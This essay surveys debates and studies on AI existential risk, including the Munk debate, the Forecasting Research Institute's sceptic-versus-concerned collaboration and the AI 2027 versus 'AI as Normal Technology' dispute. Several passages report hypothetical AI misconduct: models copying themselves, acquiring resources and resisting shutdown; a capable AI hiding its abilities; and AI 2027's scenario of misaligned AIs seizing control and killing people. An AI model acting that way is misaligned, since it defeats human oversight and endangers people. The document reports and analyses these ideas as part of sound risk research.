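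Yudkowsky's case depends on the game only if several AIs of similar strength appear and might otherwise hold each other in check. It doesn't depend on the game if one AI gets far ahead of everyone. Even with many AIs, Hotz must also assume that people would be safe among superintelligent machines at war with one another. He also needs to explain why AIs would face a one-shot game, when people cooperate through contracts, reputations and the expectation of meeting again. Yudkowsky needs a further premise too, because AIs that can keep agreements with each other might also keep them with people, as Hanson had expected in 2008.

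Even if Hotz is right about the game, AI could still be dangerous, and if he is wrong, disaster is still not certain. A listener who believed that the game was the whole crux could miss both points. It was probably not even Hotz's crux. In his blog post he said the crux was whether AIs will resemble formal systems, which might be able to prove things about each other, or "inscrutable weight matrices", the huge tables of numbers inside a neural network.

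Hotz's optimism seems to have come mostly from his expectation that AI would improve slowly and predictably. He estimated that all the world's machines could perform 2 zettaflops (a zettaflop is 10²¹ calculations a second) and all human brains 160,000. Machine capacity would have to double about 16 times to catch up, and he guessed that each doubling would take four years, or 64 years in all. He added that many problems stay hard however clever the solver is. The estimate for brains is very uncertain, and Yudkowsky would say that a slow rise can still end in a fatal gap between AIs and humans. But Hotz could still expect a slow rise even if AIs turned out to be excellent at cooperating.

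### How gaps in an argument mislead an audience

One of the speakers had just told listeners that the prisoner's dilemma was decisive, so they had an obvious reason to treat it that way. The diamond robots could also seem decisive, even though no one said they were. They are vivid and easy to doubt, so a listener who finds them absurd may feel that the whole argument has failed, although Yudkowsky had said within the first few minutes that his argument didn't depend on anything so fast.

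When a speaker leaves a premise unstated, listeners can also conclude that he has no argument. Tegmark said at the Munk debate that AI had an unparalleled "blast radius". Tim Scarfe and David Foster, in *Munk Debate on AI commentary*, thought he gave no credible account of how extinction would happen. Tegmark had given Griffiths three accounts: an AI pursues a goal that conflicts with ours, a malicious person uses an AI to kill, or companies and armies that hand decisions to AI outcompete those that don't, until people control nothing. All three are short on detail, because Tegmark also assumes that something much smarter than people would find methods that people can't list in advance. If he doesn't state that assumption, he can seem not to have thought the scenarios through. Scarfe and Foster could still reject the assumption if he stated it, since an appeal to superior intelligence can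 excuse almost any gap in an argument.

Von Wendt did much the same to LeCun. He saw "almost ridiculous optimism" in the claim that nobody would be stupid enough to build dangerous AI, and he thought LeCun and Mitchell offered only rules of thumb about past technologies. But LeCun gave reasons that went beyond a rule of thumb, citing turbojets, abandoned nuclear projects and the lack of any market for dangerous machines, though von Wendt might have found them weak.

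The side that asks the questions in a debate has an advantage that listeners may not notice. In their August 2023 debate, Hotz raised most of the challenges and Yudkowsky mostly defended himself. One commenter, who had read a summary of the debate but not watched it, complained that sceptics in discussions of AI risk often demand to know exactly what a superintelligence would do, then treat any implausible detail as proof that AI is safe. Hotz could reply that whoever makes an extraordinary claim should have to defend it. A reader of Byrnes's post thought the burden of proof should fall on the sceptics instead, because even a 0.0001 percent chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Another reader answered that, by this reasoning, people would have to take any sufficiently terrible idea seriously. Each side assumes the other has more to prove, and a debate format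 places the burden on whoever has to answer the questions.

People can mistake a disagreement about policy for one about facts because opinions on the two often go together. Tegmark had helped lead a public call for a pause in AI development, and at the debate LeCun warned that too much caution would stifle innovation. An audience member who disliked the idea of a pause therefore had a reason to vote against the motion, even though it didn't mention one. Mitchell's position shows that inferring one opinion from the other can be misleading, since she rejected the motion but told Griffiths she was very optimistic about governments' efforts to regulate AI.

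Careful and sympathetic listeners make mistakes too. Von Wendt agreed with Bengio but misreported him in his first summary, writing that Bengio put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 10 to 50 percent. Bengio corrected him in the comments. The figure was for the arrival of superhuman AI, and it came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop. Von Wendt had merged the claim that such AI will arrive with the claim that it will be catastrophic.

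### What a swing in the vote can and cannot measure

A week after the debate, Munk Debates (2023) announced that only 3 percent of the audience had changed their opinions. But 3 percent was the net change between the two votes. If the same people voted both times, the published totals allow for anything from 3 percent of the audience changing sides, all of them to LeCun and Mitchell's side, to 69 percent, with 36 percent moving to that side and 33 percent moving away from it.

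The results could also have occurred without anyone changing sides, because the second vote was by email. Suppose 1,000 people attended and all kept their opinions, but 60 percent of the motion's opponents answered the email and only 52.5 percent of its supporters did. The count would be about 352 to 198, or 64 percent for the motion.

The rule for choosing a winner also favours whichever side starts with less support. Suppose that one person in ten switches sides at random. The side in favour, which began with 67 percent, would lose 6.7 points and gain 3.3, ending with 63.6 percent, which rounds to the official result of 64 percent.

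A vote for or against also doesn't show which argument persuaded people. LeCun thought superintelligence was coming and that engineers would make it safe, while Mitchell doubted it would come in the foreseeable future. The audience could only endorse both together. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) describes the wider dispute as a contest among many factions with different ideologies, which no two-sided motion can represent.

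*Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates* (2016), by Justine Zhang and colleagues, used audience votes taken before and after debates to study what persuades people. It covered 108 debates staged by Intelligence Squared in the United States. The researchers identified words typical of each side's opening statements, then tracked who used them during the discussion. Winners were more likely to address their opponents' points, while losers kept promoting their own. A model based on these patterns predicted the winner up to 65 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for guessing.

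The link between taking up opponents' points and winning votes is modest and may not be causal, since a side with better answers may also be more willing to take up those points. Matching words also can't show whether a speaker described an opposing view fairly. But if taking up opponents' points does win votes, speakers have a reason to spend their time on those points and leave their own core intuitions unstated.

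A year later, *Winning on the Merits*, by Lu Wang and colleagues, examined whether content mattered as well as delivery in 118 debates of the same format. A model that used only the speakers' style picked the winner 66 percent of the time. When it also estimated how persuasive each topic was, it reached 74 percent, and winning sides tended to have the stronger arguments. But the model learned which arguments were strong from the audiences' votes, so "strong" means persuasive to those audiences and not necessarily correct.

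Evidence from elections suggests that debates may have little effect outside the hall. Caroline Le Pennec and Vincent Pons (2023) used surveys from 62 elections in ten countries, in which the same people said how they meant to vote and later how they had voted. Between 17 and 29 percent made up their minds in the last two months, but 56 televised debates had no detectable effect on those choices. Most voters already know a good deal about the candidates, so an audience might learn more from a debate about AI. A single vote taken straight afterwards cannot show whether it did. Organisers would find out more by tracking each person's answer, asking which claim changed it, and repeating the original question a month later.

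### Opposite verdicts on a debate in 2026

In May 2026 Yudkowsky debated an anonymous opponent who described himself as the director of an AI lab. Shapira (2026) explains in *Who Paid $10,000 to Debate Yudkowsky?* that the opponent had put $10,000 in escrow. According to Shapira, who hosted the debate on his personal channel, Yudkowsky accepted because he thought people should have a way to prove they were serious about debating him.

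*Please be serious*, a forum post by someone who shares Yudkowsky's worry about extinction, says the opponent interrupted, yelled and swore. But it mostly blames Yudkowsky, who wore a steampunk costume, for agreeing to take part, and asks him to stop appearing in public, arguing that he harms the cause. By contrast, one commenter on an essay at defenderofthebasic, who had only listened to the audio, thought the opponent was the unserious one because he had come with puns and nicknames and knew little of what Yudkowsky had written. Another commenter thought the event was a public demand rather than a debate, made in response to years of rhetoric that portrayed AI researchers as worse than Hitler.

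These comments come from a handful of people who chose to post them, so they can't show what most viewers thought. The two who disagreed about who was unserious had different things to go on, since one had the costume in mind and the other had only heard the voices, and neither judgment is evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

### The case for public debate

In autumn 2026 Scott Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to debate AI in person. Pinker replied in an open letter that he would rather not, because such debates seem confrontational and do little to find the truth. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), Alexander agreed, but said he had never proposed the debate to find the truth. He thought Pinker's public writing had been dishonourable, and joked that the law didn't let him propose a duel. They argued in writing instead, and Pinker followed with a long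 essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). Writing makes it easier to quote an opponent exactly and to look things up before answering.

Public debates reach people who would never read 700 pages of Hanson and Yudkowsky, and some viewers learn something specific from them. One viewer of the Munk debate thought LeCun and Mitchell had the best points but still moved towards Bengio, mainly because LeCun and Mitchell had said only things the viewer already believed. Von Wendt thought better of LeCun afterwards, because LeCun had acknowledged that advanced AI would be powerful and that there were things nobody should do with it. A viewer of the Hotz debate who had expected human-level AI within one to three years now thought it would take closer to ten. All three changed their minds about something narrower than who was right, and most of these changes would not show up in a vote swing.

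A debate can also establish that a question deserves discussion. One viewer of the Munk debate argued that this mattered more than who won, because the subject was moving beyond specialist forums and people are less scornful face to face than on social media. This benefits the side worried about AI risk, but Mitchell would consider it harmful because she thinks the attention belongs elsewhere.

Some organisers have changed the debate format to make speakers show what their views rest on. In *Anti-Debate Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball on AI policy*, the two guests began with an ordinary debate about regulation, then had to steelman each other's views, attack their own arguments and look for a solution together. Unlike in most steelmanning, the person whose view was being steelmanned was present and could immediately say if the improved version wasn't what they meant.

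At a conference in June 2026, Shapira debated a series of challengers and split his case into three claims, which he lists in *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity?*: superintelligence is coming soon, people will fail to give the first such systems the right aims, and the outcome would be lethal even if they succeeded. With the case split this way, LeCun could have disputed the second claim and Mitchell the first, and listeners would have known which one each of them rejected. But the audience voted on when to replace a challenger, so someone whose view took a while to explain might have been replaced before reaching the premise that mattered.

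## The Forecasting Research Institute's two-month collaboration between sceptics and the concerned

In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict the future, paid 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk to spend eight weeks questioning one another, summarising one another's views and looking for evidence that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reported the results in 2024, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published a version in December 2025. The participants learned a good deal about one another's arguments but hardly changed their forecasts.

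### The tournament of 2022

The institute had come across the disagreement a year earlier. From June to October 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. Some were experts on these threats, and others were superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of accurate short-term forecasts. The institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes the four stages participants went through, which were designed to reward accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

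The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Neither group persuaded the other much, although they often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years.

Scott Alexander suspected that the two groups still disagreed because many participants had barely encountered the arguments about extinction before, and couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, who took part, admitted that he had spent so much time on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten that smart people thought recent AI progress was hype, and he wasn't prepared to argue with them. If either was right, the groups should agree more once they had enough time and better opponents, both of which the 2023 study provided.

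### Who took part and what they did

The institute recruited 11 sceptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament and had given good reasons. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. It also recruited 11 concerned participants, whom it expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10 percent. These were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. The institute began its search for them by asking staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study.

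The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below 1 million, or its output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

The sceptics prepared by reading Holden Karnofsky's essays on why this may be the most important century in history. Most of them also attended three sessions where they could question researchers from Google DeepMind, a British research agency and Open Philanthropy. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. The two summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. Institute staff moderated about 35 of these calls and monitored an online forum, where most of the discussion took place, stepping in when an exchange became combative. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the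 median concerned participant for 31.

### How little the forecasts moved

Over the two months, the median sceptic's forecast rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the median concerned forecast fell from 25 to 20 percent. Participants persuaded each other even less than these changes suggest. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were starting to pay attention to AI. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because of the response from policymakers and the public. The concerned group's median fell only because the person in the middle went from 25 to 20 percent, and that person was reacting to how seriously others had begun to take the risk.

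A few people did change their minds about the substance. One concerned participant, who had reasoned from what happened to other human species after *Homo sapiens* appeared, found that record less bleak than they had thought and lowered their forecast from 22.9 to 17.5 percent. One sceptic raised theirs from 0.4 to 1.1 percent, partly because they had come to see an AI with no connection to people as more likely. Small changes are not unusual in such projects. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, only about 34 percent of scholars who had worked with an opponent reported that beliefs had shifted.

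When the institute asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60 percent of humanity within five years, the median concerned participant said 32 percent and the median sceptic said 1 percent, so the disagreement wasn't about whether a few people might survive somewhere remote.

### What each side made of the other's case

At the end, each participant named the three best arguments on each side. Rosenberg and colleagues sorted the answers into themes, which the table compares.

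| Argument | Given by the side that holds it | Given in the other side's summary |
|---|---|---|
| **For lower risk (sceptics)** | | |
| Extinction needs many things to go wrong | Yes | Yes |
| Killing everyone is hard | Yes | Yes |
| The case for danger is theoretical | Yes | Yes |
| People will probably keep AI under control | Yes | Yes |
| There is too little evidence that AI will want to harm people | Yes | No |
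| 2100 is too soon | Yes | No |
| **For higher risk (concerned)** | | |
| Survival needs many things to go right | Yes | No |
| Past frequencies are a poor guide to something unprecedented | Yes | Yes |
| AI is progressing fast | Yes | Yes |
| AIs with very different goals may all seek resources and resist shutdown | Yes | Yes |
| Giving AI the right aims is a hard technical problem | Yes | Yes |
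| Competition makes developers careless | Yes | Yes |
| Powerful technology that nobody understands well is risky in itself | No | Yes |
| Even unlikely dangers call for great caution | Rarely | Yes |

Most of the arguments appear in both columns, so neither side had spent two months arguing against a distorted version of the other's view. But some of the arguments that appear in only one column are important.

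A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study noticed that the concerned group's opening point, that survival needs many things to go right, was missing from the sceptics' version. That point mirrors the sceptics' leading argument, that catastrophe needs many things to go wrong. Suppose a sceptic thinks catastrophe requires five separate failures and gives each a 25 percent chance. Multiplying them gives about 0.1 percent, which was the sceptics' median. Suppose someone else thinks survival requires five separate successes and gives each a 95 percent chance. Survival then has a 77 percent chance and catastrophe 23 percent, which is near the concerned group's median. The second person's estimate of catastrophe is more than 200 times the sceptic's, even though they give each step a 95 percent chance of going well and the sceptic gives it only 75 percent.

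Teshi, a concerned participant (all participants' names are aliases), called these two ways of reasoning "default-success" and "default-failure". The choice of default looks like a core intuition on both sides, and the multiplication does nothing to support it.

The sceptics may have heard the missing point and found it weak. Wesley, one of the concerned, told the sceptic Blake on a call that there were loads of ways the future could go and that very few of them left humans alive. The survey asked for the best arguments, so anyone who found this one weak had a reason to leave it out.

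Many of the sceptics thought one of the best reasons for concern was that people should prepare for terrible possibilities even if they are unlikely. The concerned group rarely argued this way, presumably because most of them didn't think a catastrophe was that unlikely. For someone who believes the chance is 0.1 percent, precaution is the most reasonable case for worry. The sceptics had based their steelman of the concerned group's view on their own assumptions, much as Ruth did when she decided that Colin must expect AI progress to stall.

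The concerned group's summary left out the claim that 2100 is too soon, although a few individuals mentioned how slowly businesses adopt new technology. Timing was one of the largest differences between the groups. The institute asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450.

Some sceptics also seem to have misattributed to the concerned participants the view that AI would be hostile. Blake asked who in their right mind would try to hunt down every last cockroach, and another sceptic, Flint, asked why anyone should assume "relentlessly hostile intent". But the concerned participants' arguments mostly didn't depend on hostility. Xander expected an AI to want the atoms and energy that people use. Vincent suggested that it might just be trying to add money to a bank account and eventually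 stop providing for people. The sceptics had encountered this kind of argument, since Flint elsewhere considered an AI that destroys everything for raw material, but some of them kept returning to an AI that wants to kill.

Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that misunderstanding was probably not the main reason for the disagreement. They call their evidence "moderate" in the report's summary and "strong" in its conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because they judged how well the summaries matched themselves and never directly asked participants whether the other group had understood them. Some participants volunteered that it hadn't. An Ideological Turing Test, with the participants as judges, would have been stricter.

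The researchers also allow that there may be a deeper understanding than being able to summarise an argument, and that it may take longer to reach. Yudkowsky had similarly told Ngo that people would need exercises to grasp his model. The study therefore rules out the simplest explanation, that the sceptics had never properly heard the case for concern, but it provides much less evidence on whether either side could have reasoned from the other's starting point.

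### Measuring a crux

The participants and the institute's staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all about events before 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes forecasting each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four more. For every question, they estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers calculated the chance of catastrophe if the event didn't happen.

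The report compares the questions by their value of information, which is how much a person expects to learn about the main question from the answer to a smaller one. In its example, a concerned participant puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent and finds a crux with a 20 percent chance of coming true. They will lower their forecast to 6.2 percent if it does and raise it to 29.7 percent if it doesn't. Weighted by their probabilities, the two new forecasts have to average out to the original, and they do, since 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25.

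The researchers measured this using log scores. A forecaster's log score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, so someone who was certain and right scores 0, and everyone else scores less. This participant gave an AI catastrophe a 25 percent probability, so their expected score is 0.25 × log(0.25) + 0.75 × log(0.75), or about −0.244 with base-10 logarithms. Learning the answer to the crux would raise that by about 0.013 on average, which is the crux's value of information. That is about 5 percent of the 0.244 they would gain from an oracle who revealed whether AI would cause a catastrophe.

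At least half the concerned group had a question about as good as this one. The median sceptic's best question was worth nearly 10 percent as much as an oracle, but a sceptic who is already almost certain has far less to learn from an oracle.

Both sides can learn something from the answer to a question without moving closer together, so the researchers also measured value of discrimination, which is how much less two people expect to disagree once they know the answer. They give the example of Alice, who puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent, and Bob, who puts it at 40 percent. Both think extinction is 90 percent likely if AI transforms the economy by 2030 and less than 1 percent likely if it doesn't. They disagree because Alice gives that transformation a 1 percent chance and Bob gives it a 44 percent chance. By 2030 they will know whether it has happened, and almost all of their disagreement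 about extinction will be gone.

The measure can also be negative. If Alice and Bob would draw opposite conclusions from the same event, they should expect to disagree more once it has happened.

### Why the best crux would close only 5 percent of the gap

No question in the study would reduce disagreement nearly as much as the one about Alice and Bob. The best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers compared each sceptic with each concerned participant, making 121 pairs. This question would reduce disagreement more than any other for 49 of the pairs. The next best question would do so for only seven.

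By one of the study's rankings, Blake and a concerned participant called Yael were the typical pair for this question. Blake put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2 percent and Yael at 22.9 percent, a gap of 22.7 points. If METR found these abilities, Blake would go up to 0.22 percent and Yael to 30.5 percent, widening the gap to about 30 points. If it didn't, Blake would stay at almost 0.2 percent and Yael would go down to 19.4 percent, narrowing the gap to about 19 points.

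To combine the two outcomes, the researchers assumed a 22 percent chance that METR would find these abilities, a compromise between Blake's 15 percent and Yael's 31.5 percent. The average gap is then about 21.7 points, one point less than before. On the study's own logarithmic measure, the disagreement shrinks by 5.35 percent.

The answer to the question would therefore move Blake and Yael in the same direction, Yael much further than Blake. Their forecasts would end up closer mainly if nothing alarming happened and Yael became less worried. The median sceptic would react more strongly than Blake, going from 0.1 to 1 percent if METR found these abilities, but gave that finding only a 1 percent chance.

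Even a perfectly open-minded sceptic who starts at 0.1 percent can't expect to change their mind much. Their present forecast has to equal the average of the forecasts they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. If they thought there was more than a 10 percent chance of ending up at 1 percent, that possibility alone would put the average above 0.1 percent. By the same reasoning, they can give at most a 0.4 percent chance to ending up at 25 percent, where the median concerned participant began.

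One sceptic's forecast conflicted with this rule during the study. The sceptic had put the risk at 0.000001 percent, then said on a call that there was perhaps a 50 percent chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upwards. They then thought the forecast might already be too low and decided to multiply it by ten.

The 5 percent figure also depends on how likely the participants thought each event was. The researchers recalculated the METR question's value of information for the sceptics, using the concerned group's probabilities that METR would find these abilities. The sceptics' median value rose more than a hundredfold. If the concerned group is right about what METR will find, the sceptics will learn much more by 2030 than they expect to.

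### Opposite conclusions from the same event

A crux can also fail because people interpret the event differently. Five concerned participants would have raised their forecasts by 5 to 20 points if METR found that AI models could copy themselves and avoid shutdown. Ume, who was also concerned, would have lowered the forecast from 60 percent to 3 percent. Ume reasoned that a dangerous AI clever enough to do these things would hide its abilities, so one that openly demonstrated them would probably have the right aims.

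The participants also disagreed about what rapid economic growth would mean. One question asked whether, by 2070, world output would exceed its previous record by 15 percent in a single year. The median concerned participant gave this a 43 percent chance and the median sceptic 2 percent. Across both groups, ten people said such growth would make a catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely and four saw no effect. Vincent thought an AI able to drive such growth would also be powerful enough to be dangerous. Stella, who was concerned too, noted that the question counted only production under human control, so growth on that scale would show that people had learned to control very powerful AI.

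After such growth, Vincent would have put the risk at 60 percent and Stella at 1 percent. Two people on opposite sides could argue for hours about whether AI will transform the economy without discovering that they disagree about whether that would be good news.

For each group, the most informative question about events before 2030 was whether people they already trusted would change their minds. The concerned group's question was whether at least three of five named safety researchers, including Christiano, Ngo, Shah and Soares, would halve their own estimates of the risk. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6 percent, but the median sceptic's wouldn't change. The sceptics' question was whether the median superforecaster would come to put the risk at 5 percent or more.

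People can sensibly treat a trusted person's change of mind as a sign of new evidence, but it makes a poor crux for two people who trust different experts. The question about the five researchers would have widened the typical disagreement by about 10 percent, more than any other question in the study.

### Slow change and displaced species

The two groups agreed about more than a reader would guess from their headline numbers. Both thought it about 90 percent likely that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields. The median sceptic saw a 30 percent chance, and the median concerned participant a 40 percent chance, of at least one very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low wellbeing. The concerned group expected most of this danger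 before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the following centuries.

This agreement is weaker than it looks, because two people can give the same total to such a mixed list while worrying about different items. For example, the median estimate of the chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100 was 12 percent among the concerned participants and 0.02 percent among the sceptics. Still, the agreement shows that few of the sceptics thought AI harmless, and several said that even a 1 percent chance of catastrophe was far too high.

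The sceptics thought centuries could pass between very capable AI and AI that runs the world. They expected a long tail of important tasks that would still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars. They also thought useful robots would arrive much later than clever software. The median sceptic saw a 20 percent chance that people would build powerful AI but not deploy it widely. The concerned group replied that an AI could act through people or computer systems without robots, and that AI as capable as people would soon speed up AI research.

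Rosenberg and colleagues found that the two groups based these forecasts on different assumptions. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned tended to start from what has happened when a more intelligent species arrived, as when humans spread across the continents and many large mammals died out. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. But the sceptics thought it extraordinary to claim that humanity was about to end after hundreds of thousands of years, and the concerned thought it extraordinary to claim that people would go on living safely beside something much smarter.

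These are clear examples of core intuitions, and evidence can bear on both. The concerned participant who looked again at the fate of other human species changed their forecast by more than five points. The history of technology could test the sceptics' intuition in the same way, though Shah and Bensinger had already disagreed about which past cases resemble AI.

The researchers also found that the concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help predict the future. Blake said that when theory meets reality, "reality usually overwhelms theory". Wesley didn't accept that the argument for concern was long. In Wesley's view, people are trying to build something powerful enough to kill everyone, they seem to be making progress, and they don't know how to control what it would want.

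Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about what this difference meant. One said that before calling it a difference in worldview, people would need to know whether the concerned group also trusted long arguments on other subjects, because trusting them only about AI might be special pleading. Another thought that the concerned group had to rely on long arguments because nothing like an AI catastrophe has ever happened. Sceptics can point to the historical record, while anyone who expects a break with it has to explain why.

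The first commenter replied that this didn't make long arguments any more reliable, and that if an argument fails to move smart people chosen for their forecasting record, this strongly suggests it isn't good enough. The reply is somewhat persuasive, especially because the sceptics had spent many hours on the arguments. But the superforecasters had earned their record mostly on geopolitical questions that had answers within two years, and nobody knows how well that skill carries over to forecasts about 2100.

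### Objections to the study

With 11 people on each side, chance could have affected many of the results. To test how much the ranking of the cruxes depended on chance, the researchers repeatedly drew samples of 11 people at random from each group of 11, so some people counted more than once and others not at all. The concerned group's top two questions stayed near the top, but much of the sceptics' ranking was noise.

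The institute chose participants because they disagreed, so the study offers little evidence about people with moderate views, and its two medians don't represent AI experts or forecasters in general. Initial forecasts also varied within each group, from 4 to 65 percent among the concerned and from almost zero to 3 percent among the sceptics.

Open Philanthropy paid for the study, and its staff recommended or approved the concerned experts and suggested reading for the sceptics. Many of the concerned also worked on AI safety, so, as one commenter pointed out, they had more to lose by deciding that the risk was small. If this arrangement favoured the concerned side, it is more striking that the sceptics hardly changed their minds. A more serious limitation is that the concerned group spent less than half as long on the project as the sceptics, and only the sceptics had extra reading and expert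 sessions. The study is therefore a better test of whether the sceptics had missed the case for concern than of whether the concerned had missed the case for scepticism.

The conditional forecasts may be the weakest part. One question was about AI causing two disasters within three years, the second worse than the first. In a ten-minute forecast, the median concerned participant put the risk of existential catastrophe at 37 percent if this happened. After about an hour's thought on nearly the same question, the median was 17 percent, which meant the disasters now lowered the group's estimate of the risk instead of raising it.

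People may also misjudge what would change their minds. Concerned participants often expected new policies to make little difference to their forecasts, but when they lowered those forecasts during the study, the reason they gave most often was attention from policymakers.

Even the best crux may not produce an answer that both sides accept. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on LessWrong found the crux's wording confusing and thought that meeting one condition would take a team of human engineers. A sceptic called Eve suspected that safety organisations had strong incentives to conclude that a model had technically passed.

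### How the short-term forecasts have fared

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament*, both the superforecasters and the domain experts had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. For the mathematical olympiad and three standard tests of language models, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to the results that AI achieved, and the domain experts 24.6 percent.

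This counts against the sceptics' belief that change is usually slow, at least for AI's abilities. But climate technology, such as machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, progressed more slowly than both groups had expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change.

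The institute found no link between how accurate people had been and how much risk they saw by 2100. That may be partly because participants differed little in accuracy, and because the scores combined AI with subjects such as bioweapons and renewable energy. The results also bear more directly on the sceptics of 2023 than on the concerned, because all the sceptics had taken part in the tournament, whereas the institute had recruited the concerned group separately.

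Nearly all the cruxes from the 2023 study run until 2030, so it is too early to score the two groups on them. Rosenberg and colleagues also leave open how much people should trust the better-scoring group on the risk up to 2100.

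## The authors of "AI 2027" and of "AI as Normal Technology", 2025 and 2026

One of the widest disagreements in the Forecasting Research Institute's study was over how long very capable AI would take to change the world. "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology", two long answers to that question, happened to come out within two weeks of each other in April 2025. The two groups of writers then debated for more than a year, politely and often in person, and still had trouble working out where they disagreed.

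### A month-by-month story and a theory of adoption

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. By early 2026 its AI systems have made its research on algorithms 50 percent faster. In January 2027 they can triple the pace, and during that year they go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outdoing every human at every task. The story then has two endings. In one, the company slows down for a few months and its AI turns out to have the right aims, though nobody had time to make sure. In the other, which the authors thought more likely, the United States and China keep racing, AI systems with aims of their own come to run both countries, and in 2030 they kill nearly everyone with a biological weapon.

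The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the rival view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades. In their account, researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people start to use the products, and institutions slowly reorganise around them. Each stage can only move so fast, so faster invention does little to speed up the last one. They expect people to stay in control throughout, and controlling AI to become a growing part of people's work.

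The core intuition behind *AI 2027* is that AI's present limits are specific to today's systems, and that self-improvement will soon make them irrelevant. Kokotajlo and colleagues give the example of a model whose training cost has halved every year. If AI then makes research 100 times faster, the cost halves every 3.65 days. If human researchers would have run out of improvements after five to ten years, the AI will run out after about 18 to 37 days. Kokotajlo and colleagues accept that research has limits, but they expect AI to reach them within weeks.

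Narayanan and Kapoor's core intuition is that the limits that matter lie outside the AI system, in testing, regulation, habits and institutions, and that better algorithms can't remove them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give the example of medicine, where clinical trials may delay new drugs more than discovery does. Suppose a drug takes three years to discover and seven to test. If AI makes discovery 100 times faster, patients get the drug after about seven years instead of ten. *AI 2027* could answer that AI research has no clinical trials, so AI companies get nearly the full benefit of faster research, and that the AI they build will then find ways to shorten clinical trials.

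Both titles misled readers. In November 2025 the *AI 2027* authors added a note saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median dates were somewhat later. Some readers took "normal" in *AI as Normal Technology* to mean unimportant or predictable, and Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) say in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. They also found it strange that interest surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people that August. They expect AI's effects to be slow even if its abilities keep improving quickly, so a weak product is no evidence for their view.

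### What Alexander took the cruxes to be

In mid-2025, Scott Alexander, who had rewritten *AI 2027* to make it more engaging, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He disputed six claims he found in their essay: that AI will spread slowly, that AI progress has strict speed limits, that superintelligence is meaningless or impossible, that people can control AI without giving it the right aims, that policymakers can set "speculative" risks aside, and that they needn't prepare for distant ones.

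On the first claim, Narayanan and Kapoor had examined about 50 uses of prediction software in areas such as criminal justice and insurance, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. Alexander thought they were looking at the most cautious users, whereas the boldest would determine how quickly AI was adopted. A hospital may take years to buy software that predicts sepsis, but he cited a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and he thought most of that use had not gone through their institutions. The scenario in *AI 2027* also depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces, and he saw no obstacle to AI companies using their own latest models immediately.

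Narayanan and Kapoor argued that some learning can't be hurried, and that self-driving cars took two decades because mistakes on real roads are dangerous. Alexander answered that some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours, so the delay shows only that AI has needed far more data than people do, which could change. One of his readers, who had taught adults to ride motorcycles, objected that learners seem to steer correctly without being taught how, which suggests that evolution had already given them much of the skill. If so, the comparison with teenagers is weaker evidence of how quickly a machine could learn to drive from scratch.

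But Alexander thought the biggest disagreement was about recursive self-improvement, which he noted was "something of a sideshow" in his opponents' essay. He expected it to begin within two to ten years and to produce AI that would make all their calculations about what AI can't do irrelevant.

### Why self-improvement was not their crux

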